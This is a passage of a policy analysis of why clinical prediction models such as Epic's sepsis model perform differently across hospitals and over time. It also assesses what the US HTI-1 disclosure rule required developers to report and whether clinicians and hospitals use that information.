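Part of the reason is statistical, since patients who resemble each other are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) cite an evaluation of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the data used to build them to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike. The Wells score, which estimates the likelihood of a blood clot in a deep vein, is an extreme case. It was built for outpatients, and *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes that it did only slightly better than chance among patients already in hospital.

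Predictors can also mean different things in different departments. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) examined nine services of one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Significance depends partly on how many patients each service has, so these percentages may exaggerate the contrast. Still, only lactate was associated with sepsis in all nine services. Fixed-rule scores lost accuracy in services where their components were less informative, while the machine learning models lost less accuracy.

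A hospital can't tell from prevalence alone whether a model will do better or worse there. Sepsis models tend to do worse where sepsis is common. But in an international study of ovarian tumours, models ranked patients better at specialist cancer centres, where 26% of the tumours were malignant, than at other hospitals, where 10% were. Prevalence alone also doesn't show whether a model will overestimate or underestimate risk. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model of coronary artery disease that overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, even though 44% of patients there had the disease, compared with 31% of the patients used to develop the model.

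A developer could learn a good deal in advance about how a model's accuracy varies by testing it at many kinds of hospital and reporting results separately for each site and department. A few sites are not enough. Epic's own tests of the second version covered three sites and gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, a much narrower range than Wong and colleagues found at four others. Developers can also train on more varied patients. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) credits this with making models of delirium, sepsis and kidney injury generalise better. But a developer cannot calculate a model's accuracy at a hospital whose records it has never seen.

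### Different definitions of the outcome

Two hospitals can run the same model on similar patients and report different accuracy because they count different people as having the condition. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC of the second version of Epic's sepsis model varied with the definition of sepsis, and so did the number of cases. Among the same 198,494 encounters, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under the CDC's surveillance definition, and 2,366 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure. Among patients who went home from the emergency department, the counts were 374, 6 and 44, respectively.

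The choice of sepsis definition can make a model look better on one measure and worse on another. The model's AUROC was highest with the Medicare definition. But at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for each definition, 6.8% of alerts were correct under the Medicare definition, compared with 11.4% under Sepsis-3. Fewer patients met the Medicare definition, so a larger share of flagged patients counted as false alarms.

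Diagnostic definitions can also change while patients stay the same. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* cites a study of sepsis diagnoses after the agency that runs Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories. Diagnoses of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, and the reported death rate among patients with a sepsis diagnosis fell. A hospital that checked a model against billing codes across that date would have seen the model's apparent accuracy change because of the new coding rather than anything in the model.

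A developer chooses the definition it trains on and can test the model against other common definitions before release. It knows less about how a particular hospital's doctors and billing staff apply a definition, so the hospital has to check that by reading a sample of its own records.

### Different recording and testing habits

A model's inputs depend on what staff do as well as on patients' condition. Staff order the test, choose the machine and enter the result, and the model can learn from those choices.

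One research team trained a neural network to detect hip fractures on X-rays and got an AUROC of 0.78. When they compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched patients on hospital processes, including the scanner model and the urgency of the order, it dropped to 0.52. Almost all of the network's apparent accuracy had come from the circumstances of the X-ray and from patient characteristics that a doctor would know anyway. The network would lose much of that signal at a hospital that used one scanner for everybody. A developer could find this problem as the team did, without another hospital's data, by using records of how staff took each image. An ordinary test on held-out images from the same hospitals would have missed it, because those images contained the same clues.

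Blood tests can provide similar clues. Finlayson and colleagues cite research in which the timing of a laboratory order was often more useful to a model than the result. If a hospital adds that test to a standard bundle of admission orders, risk scores may rise even though patients are no sicker. Epic's first sepsis model had a related weakness, since much of its apparent accuracy came from clinicians' own orders.

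A change of software can also make a model less accurate. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital switched data systems from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements in slightly different ways. Changing how the model received its inputs fixed the problem. Even more careful measurement can reduce accuracy. A model trained on rough blood pressure readings has weights that fit those readings, so its predictions may be worse at a hospital that measures blood pressure under a strict protocol.

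*Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* proposes estimating, before a model goes into use, how differences in the way inputs are measured will affect its performance. This requires knowing what the differences are. A developer can state how its training hospitals measured each input and which inputs depend on clinicians' decisions. Only the hospital using the model knows its own practices and when it plans to change its laboratory equipment, order sets or software.

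### A target that misses the real need

A model can predict its target accurately and still direct help to the wrong people. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The algorithm was typical of tools that affected millions of patients. The study found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

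The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Sick people usually cost more to treat, but Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them at the same level of illness, and the algorithm scored them as lower risk. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Checking the scores against later costs would not have exposed the problem, because the algorithm predicted cost. The size of the error probably also differs between hospitals, because it depends on how unequal access to care is among each hospital's patients. No test of cost predictions measures that inequality.

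This problem was easier for the developer to foresee than any of the others, because the developer chose the target. With data on both cost and illness, it could have made the same comparison as the researchers. A hospital could have made it too, but only if it knew that the score predicted cost, which the developer could have stated in one line of documentation.

### Drift

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "dataset shift" for a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. When the mismatch grows over time, the model's performance drifts. The best-known sudden case is Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan. The paper reports that the hospital's AI committee deactivated the model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. Fever had been a reasonable sign of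 bacterial sepsis before the pandemic, but it became a much poorer one once the wards were full of patients with COVID-19.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured how much sepsis alerts had increased at Michigan and three other health systems, using a threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
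|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many low-risk patients and so raised the share with alerts, but this explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14%, not 21%. The rest of the rise must have come from patients who were sicker than before or whose data resembled those of septic patients.

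Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their results don't show whether the model had become less accurate. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because patients with severe COVID-19 were dangerously ill. But hospitals had planned their responses for bacterial sepsis, and too many alerts are a problem for nurses even when the alerts are correct. Three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, Michigan paused the alerts because of nurses' complaints.

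Slow drift is harder to notice. EuroSCORE predicts whether patients will die in hospital after heart surgery, and the 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes its record across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died, so it was predicting nearly three times as many deaths as occurred. Anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved, and surgeons may have become willing to operate on sicker patients. Over the same period, the AUROC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would not have noticed the problem.

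More complex models drift as well. Researchers built several models of kidney injury on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tracked the models' performance until 2012. All of them, from simple regressions to neural networks, increasingly overestimated the risk, while their AUROCs stayed near 0.75. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tests an intensive care sepsis model, built on data from 2008 to 2010, on patients admitted between 2017 and 2019. For every 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008 to 2010.

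The most recent evidence on Epic's model is more reassuring. Dutta and colleagues calculated the second version's performance every week from March to August 2024 and detected no drift. But the study lasted under six months, so it could easily have missed drift as slow as EuroSCORE's.

A developer can know that a model will become less accurate over time, and can estimate how fast by testing it on successive years of old data. But the developer could not have predicted when the pandemic would happen, and it doesn't know when a hospital will merge with another or open a cancer ward. The hospital will usually see the first signs, sometimes just a jump in the number of alerts.

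### Predictions that change the outcome

All the mechanisms described so far would operate even if nobody looked at the predictions. Once clinicians act on the predictions, they can affect the outcomes that the hospital later uses to evaluate the model.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A cancer centre wants to spare some dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows and reserves the treatment for patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre is withholding it from the patients who would benefit.

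To illustrate the effect on the AUROC, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and radiotherapy doubles six-month survival for those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumour | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumour | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

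The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly, and the new policy made them do worse. Twenty more patients died, but the model's AUROC rose because outcomes now fit its predictions better, so anyone monitoring the AUROC would conclude that the model was a success.

The reverse can happen with a sepsis alert. If the alert leads to early antibiotics that prevent organ failure, some flagged patients never meet the definition of sepsis. The hospital counts them as false alarms, so the AUROC falls because the alert worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, either a rise or a fall in the AUROC can accompany benefit or harm, depending on whether the outcome is good or bad and on whom clinicians treated before the model was introduced. In the paper's 2023 preprint, they suggest that the Michigan validation of Epic's model might need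 to be reinterpreted for this reason. This effect seems unlikely to explain much of the poor result, since most patients the model correctly flagged got timely antibiotics anyway.

Calibration is no more reliable as a guide to whether a model helps patients. The same paper proves that if a model is well calibrated both before and after clinicians start using it, then either they did not change anyone's treatment or the changes did not affect outcomes. A useful model should change the risks it predicts. The proof assumes a single yes-or-no patient characteristic and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one, so it does not apply directly to a sepsis model with dozens of inputs. Even for such a model, though, stable performance after deployment is probably not evidence of benefit.

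The problem can begin in the training data. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that most prediction models learn from records that include patients who had already received the treatment being decided on. If doctors treated a group of dangerously ill patients successfully, the records show that such patients usually survive, and the model predicts a low risk for them. If a clinician then withholds treatment because the predicted risk is low, the patient's actual risk will be higher than predicted.

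A developer can find out how doctors treated the patients in its training data, and it can say whether the model predicts risk with usual treatment or without any treatment. It can't know what a hospital's clinicians will do with the predictions. To find that out, the hospital has to check whether treatment decisions changed and whether patients fared better, because measuring accuracy won't reveal either. Comparing outcomes before and after the model is introduced is weak evidence because other things change at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a trial that randomly assigns which caregivers see the predictions.

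## What did HTI-1 require developers to disclose, and what did they disclose?

HTI-1 required makers of certified health record software to tell hospitals about each predictive model they supplied, using a list of 31 items called source attributes. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes the rule as the closest the United States had come to requiring model cards for clinical AI. With narrow exceptions, developers had to fill in 20 items and could mark the other 11 as unavailable. Most of those 11 concerned how well the model worked on patients outside the developer's own data, and Epic's first sepsis model did badly on such patients.

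Hospitals could read the entries in their record software, but developers did not have to publish them, so there is little evidence of what developers wrote. Developers also had to publish a summary of how they managed risk. An audit of 35 developers found that these summaries were often incomplete, although all 35 were certified.

### Documentation before the rule

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short structured document that describes a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. A year later Mark Sendak and colleagues proposed the Model Facts label, a similar summary for clinicians who use a model. Other groups wrote their own guidelines. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) pooled 15 guidelines and counted 220 different items.

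Model cards included nine of the pooled list's ten fairness items, and the Model Facts label included none. The label had slightly more on how a hospital would use the model, and it was the only guideline with a full worked example of a model that a health system had deployed. Across all 15 guidelines, 104 items covered how the developer built and tested the model, while only four covered assessing whether it would be useful.

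Lu and colleagues then checked the documents, called model briefs, that Epic provided for 12 of its models. The median brief contained 39% of the items that applied to it, and the fullest contained 47%. These percentages are approximate, since any two reviewers agreed on only 76% of their judgements. They also sound worse than they are, because nobody could make much use of a document that covered all 220 items. The pattern of what was missing is more informative:

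| Item | Briefs that included it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 12 |
| How to use the model in care | 12 |
| Positive predictive value | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 5 |
| External validation | 4 |
| Performance by subgroup | 4 |
| Specificity | 1 |
| Calibration plot | 0 |
| Confidence intervals or similar | 0 |

A hospital needs both the model's sensitivity and its specificity to work out what share of alerts would be correct at the hospital's own rate of disease. At most one of the 12 briefs gave both.

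The brief for the first sepsis model was also old. As of early 2021, Epic had not updated it since December 2016, according to Lu and colleagues' supplement. The brief listed medication orders among the model's inputs and described the output as the probability that a patient would soon become "septic or near septic". It contained 71% of the applicable items on the Model Facts label and 47% of those on model cards. A hospital could therefore have had a fairly complete label for a model that ranked its patients poorly by risk.

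After Lu and colleagues released a preprint criticizing Epic's documents and talked to the company's data scientists, Epic added confidence intervals, its method for handling missing data and more detail on the algorithms. Some of the gaps evidently existed because nobody had pressed Epic to fill them, which suggests that a legal requirement could help.

### Which tools the rule covered

ONC published HTI-1 in the Federal Register on 9 January 2024 and gives its effective date as 8 February. The rule replaced an older certification criterion for decision support. Developers had to update their software and provide it to customers by 31 December 2024 for it to keep meeting the federal definition of a basic record system. From 1 January 2025 they also had to keep the information current. HTI-5 will end these duties after just under two years.

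The duties applied to predictive decision support interventions, which learn from data instead of following preset rules. According to ONC's (2024) resource guide for developers, their output can be a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis, and the definition allows other kinds.

The definition is broad, with no minimum level of risk and no list of medical uses. It covers a model that predicts suicide attempts as well as one trained on past messages to route new ones to the right staff member. It does not cover a body mass index calculator, because that formula doesn't come from training data. ONC also excluded unsupervised models, which look for patterns in unlabeled data, because it thought developers could not feasibly describe many of the attributes for them.

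HTI-1 covered generative tools. ONC's example is a language model that drafts clinical notes and so supports decisions about what to write in the record. Such a model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and the text contains the right answer. ONC reasoned that a developer can therefore measure the model's accuracy, which it could not do for an unsupervised model. But the attributes are harder to report for generative tools. A developer can compare sepsis alerts with sepsis cases, but it is much less obvious what figure to enter for the validity of a drafted note.

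If a language model took only free text as input, ONC allowed its developer to state that the training data did not include variables such as race, language or social circumstances. This seems too generous, because doctors often mention these things in their notes, even if the training data left out the record's structured fields for them.

### The 31 source attributes

ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists the attributes in nine categories. This table paraphrases the categories as questions that a hospital could use them to answer.

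| Category | Items | Questions it could answer for a hospital | Items a developer could mark unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the model, who funded it, and what does its output mean? | 0 |
| Purpose | 4 | Which patients, users and decisions is it meant for? | 0 |
| Cautioned out-of-scope use | 2 | When should we avoid using it, and what are its known limits? | 0 |
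| Development details and input features | 4 | Which patients supplied the training data, and do they resemble ours? | 0 |
| Process to ensure fairness | 2 | What did the developer do to find and reduce bias? | 0 |
| External validation process | 4 | Has anyone tested it elsewhere, and on whom? | 4 |
| Quantitative measures of performance | 5 | How accurate and fair is it, and has it improved patients' outcomes? | 3 |
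| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How does anyone monitor it, and how well does it work here? | 2 |
| Update and continued validation schedule | 2 | How often does the developer update or correct it? | 2 |

ONC set no minimum for validity or fairness, and it left industry, academia and professional bodies to work out how to measure them for each use. This was reasonable, since a sepsis alert and a message router need different tests. But it meant a developer could enter an AUROC and nothing else, as in some of the older Epic briefs.

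The category on input features also covered only some of a model's inputs. Developers had to disclose whether a model used any of nine kinds of patient information that are important for judging fairness: race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social determinants of health, and health status assessments. These nine were a minimum, so developers could list other inputs, such as laboratory results, vital signs or medication orders, but the rule did not require it.

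HTI-1's list for predictive models also had no field for a release date or version number, although these models arguably need one more than "evidence-based" tools, which follow fixed rules such as those in a clinical guideline. The separate list of 13 attributes for evidence-based tools did include release and revision dates. Hospitals were running two versions of Epic's sepsis model at the same time, so a clinician reading about "the Epic sepsis model" would want to know which version the figures described.

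### Blank fields and the duty to update

The 11 optional items were the four on the external validation process, the two on the model's accuracy and fairness in outside data, the one on studies of its effect on patients, the two on its accuracy and fairness in local data, and the two on updates. If a developer had no information for one of these items, the software had to indicate that the information was missing.

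As an illustration, the entries for a hypothetical sepsis model might include these:

| Attribute | Entry |
|---|---|
| Validity in test data from the same source as the training data | AUROC 0.83 in patients held out from the three training hospitals |
| Validity in external data | Not available for review |
| Validity in local data | Not available for review |

All three entries would have complied with the rule. The blank ones still have some value, because a buyer can see that the developer has no outside test and ask for one before signing a contract. Allowing blanks for local data also made sense, since a hospital that has just installed a model has no local results yet.

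However, a developer could not leave an item blank once it had the information. ONC gives the example of a model tested for fairness at a customer's site after deployment. If the developer learns of the result, it must add that result to the attributes. This may have been the most valuable part of the scheme, since every other hospital with the same model could then see what one hospital had found.

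ONC also made an exception for models taken from the medical literature, such as LACE+, which predicts readmissions. A health record developer that includes such a model may never have seen its training data. The developer could state that the demographic details, which were otherwise required, were unavailable and that nobody could reconstruct them.

As of May 2024, ONC had no test procedure for the criterion, and enforcement relied largely on developers attesting to a certification body that their software complied. The body could ask for more documents, but the rule did not require it to check whether an AUROC was correct or whether a description of the training data was useful to a hospital.

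### Whose models developers had to describe

All certified software had to contain the fields, but a developer had to fill them in only for models that it supplied as part of its certified product. A developer supplied a model if it took responsibility for the model within that product, regardless of who had built it. ONC interpreted taking responsibility to mean explicitly offering customers the technical means to use the model. Epic would therefore have had to describe its own sepsis model and any other company's model that it offered as part of its certified software. A developer could not avoid the duty by having a subsidiary build the model.

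If a hospital bought a model from another company or built its own, HTI-1 did not require the record developer to describe it, even if the model used data from the record system and displayed its alerts there. HTI-1 also placed no duty on the outside company. The record software only had to let the hospital activate the model and enter the attributes itself. To get that information from the outside company, a hospital would have to require it in the purchase contract.

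For example, HTI-1 did not require anyone to describe COMPOSER, the sepsis model at UC San Diego, to the nurses who received its alerts, because its developers built it at the university and ran it on a platform outside the record system. Locally built models are common. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, about half of the hospitals with predictive models had built some themselves.

Developers could also obtain certification without supplying any predictive models. Drummond Group (2024) surveyed health software companies a few months before the deadline. Forty-two per cent planned to supply predictive tools within the next year, 44% did not, and 14% were undecided. Drummond thought more than half could end up supplying something that triggered the duties. The definition was so broad that some companies may not have realised a feature they already sold would count.

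### Who could read and edit the entries

The software had to make the attributes available in plain language to "a limited set of identified users". The hospital chose those users, and could include every clinician or only a few administrators. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their leadership and their software's developer to "show me the source attributes!" The rule did not specify where in the software the attributes should appear or what they should look like.

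Developers also had to let authorised users change the entries and add new attributes. A hospital that retested a model three months after installing it, for instance, could replace the old figure for local validity with the new one. Hospitals could therefore keep their own measurements alongside the developer's figures, but the rule applied to developers, so no hospital had to enter anything. Developers were not responsible for the accuracy of what customers entered.

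HTI-1 required software to let users give feedback on evidence-based tools that appear in a clinician's workflow, and to let the hospital export that feedback. Each record had to include the tool, the action taken, any comment, the user, the date and the location, so a hospital could see which wards dismissed an alert most often. HTI-1 did not require the same for predictive models, even though their false alarms were among the best-known problems in the field. The San Diego team recorded nurses' answers to COMPOSER's alerts using a function it had built itself.

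### Risk management and trade secrets

HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of each predictive model they supplied. They had to analyse the model's validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, and take steps to reduce the risks they found. They also had to have policies for how they acquired, managed and used data. ONC let developers choose their own framework and examine some models more rigorously than others.

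Each developer had to publish a summary of these practices on a web page that anyone could open without registering or meeting other conditions. The certification body had to review this summary before issuing a certificate. The summary could describe the developer's general approach, whereas the attributes described individual models.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* reports that many people who commented on the proposed rule in 2023 worried about exposing trade secrets. The concern had some basis, since a competitor could learn something from a detailed account of how a company selects and tunes its models. ONC responded by limiting what the public summary had to contain. According to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), developers could leave out code, model tuning, the choice of parameters, and details of how they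 had defined individual input and output variables.

The exemption for output variables was broader than necessary. A hospital cannot interpret an accuracy figure without knowing what the developer counted as sepsis and when it considered the sepsis to have begun. A developer can disclose this in a few sentences without revealing how to copy the model. The attributes inside the software had to include a description of the model's output, but they had no separate field for how the developer had labelled its training cases.

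### What developers published

Several companies' public summaries describe procedures. Epic lists the factors that determine how closely it examines a model, including the model's complexity, the decisions it will inform and the points where people or technology might fail. Oracle (2024) describes standard assessments, such as a data assessment and an operations plan, and a "Health Model Card" that users of its record system can read. eClinicalWorks' *Summary of Intervention Risk Management Practices* (2024) notes that some of the company's AI features do not count as predictive decision support interventions.

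Smaller companies may depend on other firms for the AI itself. EHRYourWay's measures include choosing established AI vendors that have published responsible AI practices. It monitors risk by reviewing users' feedback and periodically evaluating vendors' updates. This is sensible for a company that doesn't build its own models, but it leaves a hospital two steps removed from whoever knows how the model works.

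A hospital could use such summaries to compare how seriously developers take risk, although differences might only reflect how well the summaries are written. Because the summaries describe procedures, the hospital could not use them to decide whether to switch on a particular sepsis alert.

Many summaries were incomplete even as descriptions of procedure. *Electronic Health Record Developer Adherence to Federal AI Risk Transparency Requirements*, a preprint, examined what 35 developers publicly reported about risk analysis, risk mitigation, governance and the eight characteristics. The reporting was often incomplete and varied substantially in structure and detail. Certification bodies had to review these summaries and accepted all 35 developers as meeting the requirements, so they probably checked that a summary existed without looking closely at whether it was complete. The preprint recommends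 standardised reporting and more rigorous review.

This audit did not cover the 31 attributes, and no comparable audit of them seems to have appeared. Such an audit would be hard to do because a researcher would need access to many hospitals' record software. The attributes could be better than the public summaries, since developers wrote them for paying customers who can complain, or worse, since neither the certification bodies nor the public routinely saw them.

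### Would the attributes have exposed the faults in Epic's sepsis model?

The first version of Epic's sepsis model had poor ranking, calibration and timing. If HTI-1 had been in force when hospitals adopted the model, and Epic had filled in every compulsory item honestly, the attributes would eventually have helped with the ranking but done little about the calibration or timing.

HTI-1 required developers to disclose validity in data from the same source as the training data. Epic's documentation listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, so hospitals would at first have seen a reassuring measure of how well the model ranked patients by risk. Epic could have marked external validity as unavailable until it learned of an outside test.

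That would have changed as results came in. Epic knew about the 2019 Colorado study because one of its employees was among the researchers, and about the 2021 Michigan study because the company publicly disputed it. Under ONC's reading of the duty to update, Epic would presumably have had to add both results. Customers could then have found the Michigan study's AUROC of 0.63 in their own software, without reading the medical journals.

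This is the best argument for the attributes, and it applies to other models too. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a meta-analysis of several Epic tools, including its readmission model, so outside results exist for more than the sepsis model. But the rule did not specify how to present a result that the developer disputes. Epic could have placed the Michigan figure beside a more flattering one and a paragraph of objections. The duty to update also helps only after somebody has tested the model, and hospitals had used the sepsis model for years before the Michigan team published its study.

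The attributes would probably not have revealed the poor calibration, which only a comparison of scores with outcomes would have exposed. Calibration is part of what statisticians mean by validity, but ONC did not require any particular measure of validity, and none of Epic's 12 briefs contained a calibration plot. The required description of the output might even have made matters worse, because Epic's brief described the score as a probability and so gave a hospital that read it carefully more reason to treat it as one.

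The most serious of the attributes' three faults concerned timing. No attribute required developers to specify which predictions they had counted when measuring a model's performance. Kamran and colleagues got AUROCs as far apart as 0.87 and 0.47 for the same model and patients, depending on when they stopped counting predictions. A developer could have reported either figure in the field for external validity.

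A hospital might have suspected the problem if it had known that the model used antibiotic orders. Epic's brief mentioned medication orders, but HTI-1 did not require developers to disclose that kind of input. It required them to disclose that a model used a patient's preferred language, but not that it used a doctor's decision to treat the condition the model was meant to predict. Even a hospital that knew about the input could not have told how much of the model's accuracy depended on it.

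The required item on known limitations would not have helped at the start either, because developers can't report a limitation they don't know about, and HTI-1 did not require them to look for this one. A careful developer might have found it through the required analysis of risks to validity, but the rule did not specify any tests.

The list would have worked much better for the commercial algorithm that directed extra help away from Black patients because it predicted cost instead of illness. If that algorithm had been part of certified record software, the required description of its output would have revealed that it predicted cost. The developer already knew this, having chosen to predict cost, whereas nobody knew how the sepsis model performed before treatment until someone measured it.

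Developers could never have supplied some of the information hospitals needed, such as how many flagged patients staff would have to assess for each one whose treatment was running late. HTI-1 had no field for this number. A hospital could have added a field, since the software had to accept extra attributes, but it would first have had to calculate the number from its own records.

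## Do clinicians and hospitals use the information?

A nurse or doctor would use a disclosure to decide what to do about one patient, often within minutes, while a hospital committee, which can take weeks, would use it to decide whether to switch on a model that will score thousands of patients. There is little direct evidence that either group reads the source attributes. The best experiment available suggests that explaining a prediction does little to protect clinicians from a bad model. Surveys show that most hospitals with predictive models test at least some of them, though hospitals with less money are less likely to. The surveys can't show how good the tests are.

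### Who opened the source attributes?

In December 2025, about a year after the attributes became available, ONC proposed to remove them. It said it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any of them (Federal Register, 2025).

That is a statement about missing evidence. In the same document, ONC gave usage counts for another certified function, which merges outside medication lists and similar data into a patient's record. Developers had reported these counts for 2024, including that Epic's customers had used the function to reconcile 66 million medications and 7 million allergies. ONC gave no such count for source attributes.

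Instead it cited a letter in which the record developers' trade association said that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to engage with the attributes while caring for patients. This is plausible, but the association sent the letter in April 2025, less than four months after the duties began, and its members were the companies that had to pay for the disclosures. *Nonalgorithmic* reports that ONC repeated the point in the final rule, citing as one of its reasons that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care.

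Some clinicians may never have been able to see the information, because each hospital chose which users had access. ONC's proposal refers to users "having access" since the beginning of 2025, but the number of clinicians who had it is unknown.

Clinicians with access to the information had little time to read it. *Physicians' Use of Electronic Health Record Data Elements and Decision Support Tools*, a survey about heart failure care, asked physicians how long they spent on a patient's record before a visit. Nearly a third of the cardiologists said 5 to 10 minutes, and more than a third of the general physicians said 3 to 5. Few of them seem likely to spend part of that time on a list of 31 items about a model. Most would also have had no reason to, since only about 23% of the cardiologists and 27% of the general physicians used predictive models.

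If clinicians almost never opened the attributes, that would not show that the attributes were useless, because hospital committees may use them too. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, raised about 235 alerts a month, or some 2,800 a year. Suppose the five members of a hospital committee each read the description of such a model once before approving it, and no nurse ever opens it. The first year's logs would show five openings against 2,800 alerts, a rate below 0.2%, even though the committee had the description when it needed it.

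### What clinicians say they want

Users may also ignore or misunderstand even essential information if it is poorly structured or hard to reach, according to clinicians and AI experts interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The interviewees wanted the information inside the software and available whenever a clinician uses the tool. They also suggested presentations, workshops, emails and practice sessions. One clinician thought a presentation would have more effect if doctors could use the model that same day.

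The AI experts also described a "language barrier" with clinicians, and clinicians complained about developers' jargon. Participants suggested using statistical terms clinicians already know, such as false positives. HTI-1 required plain language, but a developer could comply and still put the attributes where few people would find them.

These interviews are better evidence about how to present information than about how much demand there is for it. People who agree to discuss what they need to know about AI are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, and people often ask for information they don't later read.

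A general description of a model is also of limited use to a nurse looking at one alert, who needs to know how likely that alert is to be right. The closest available figure is the model's positive predictive value at the hospital's own threshold, but HTI-1 allowed developers to report an AUROC without it. A hospital that knows this figure could put it in the alert, where a nurse could read it in a few seconds without opening anything. At Michigan, where 12% of the patients flagged by Epic's first model had sepsis, the alert could have said that about one in eight flagged patients has sepsis.

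### Does information change what clinicians do?

Information about a model should lead clinicians to rely on the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. The best-known related test is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised experiment in which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested explanations of individual predictions.

According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states took part in the experiment between April 2022 and January 2023. Each was asked to read nine descriptions of patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure and judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The descriptions included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray.

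Clinicians judged two of the cases without AI, which gave a baseline. In three others they saw predictions from a standard model, and in another three they saw deliberately biased predictions. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction, a heat map marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

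Without AI, clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table shows how far the AI moved that figure, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model hurt clinicians' performance much more than the standard model helped it. A crude calculation from the table suggests that, without explanations, clinicians would do worse with AI than without it once about a fifth of the predictions they saw were biased. With explanations, that share would be about a third.

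Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) slightly overstates the result when it says that explanations did not mitigate the harm. Clinicians who saw explanations of biased predictions did about 2.3 points better than those who did not, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations could therefore have undone more than half of the harm or none of it. The experiment gives hospitals no good reason to rely on explanations, but it doesn't prove that they never help.

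Jabbour and colleagues' experiment also did not test the kind of information that HTI-1 required. It tested heat maps, each of which concerns one patient's X-ray and leaves the clinician to work out that the model has a general fault. HTI-1's source attributes describe the model as a whole. Under known limitations, for example, a developer could have written that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A clinician might well act on that warning, particularly if the software showed it only for patients of that age. The experiment is good evidence against expecting clinicians to detect a faulty model from its explanations, but much weaker evidence about whether a plain warning would work. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour concluded that better explanations are needed, saying that clinicians must be able to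 understand why a model reaches a decision.

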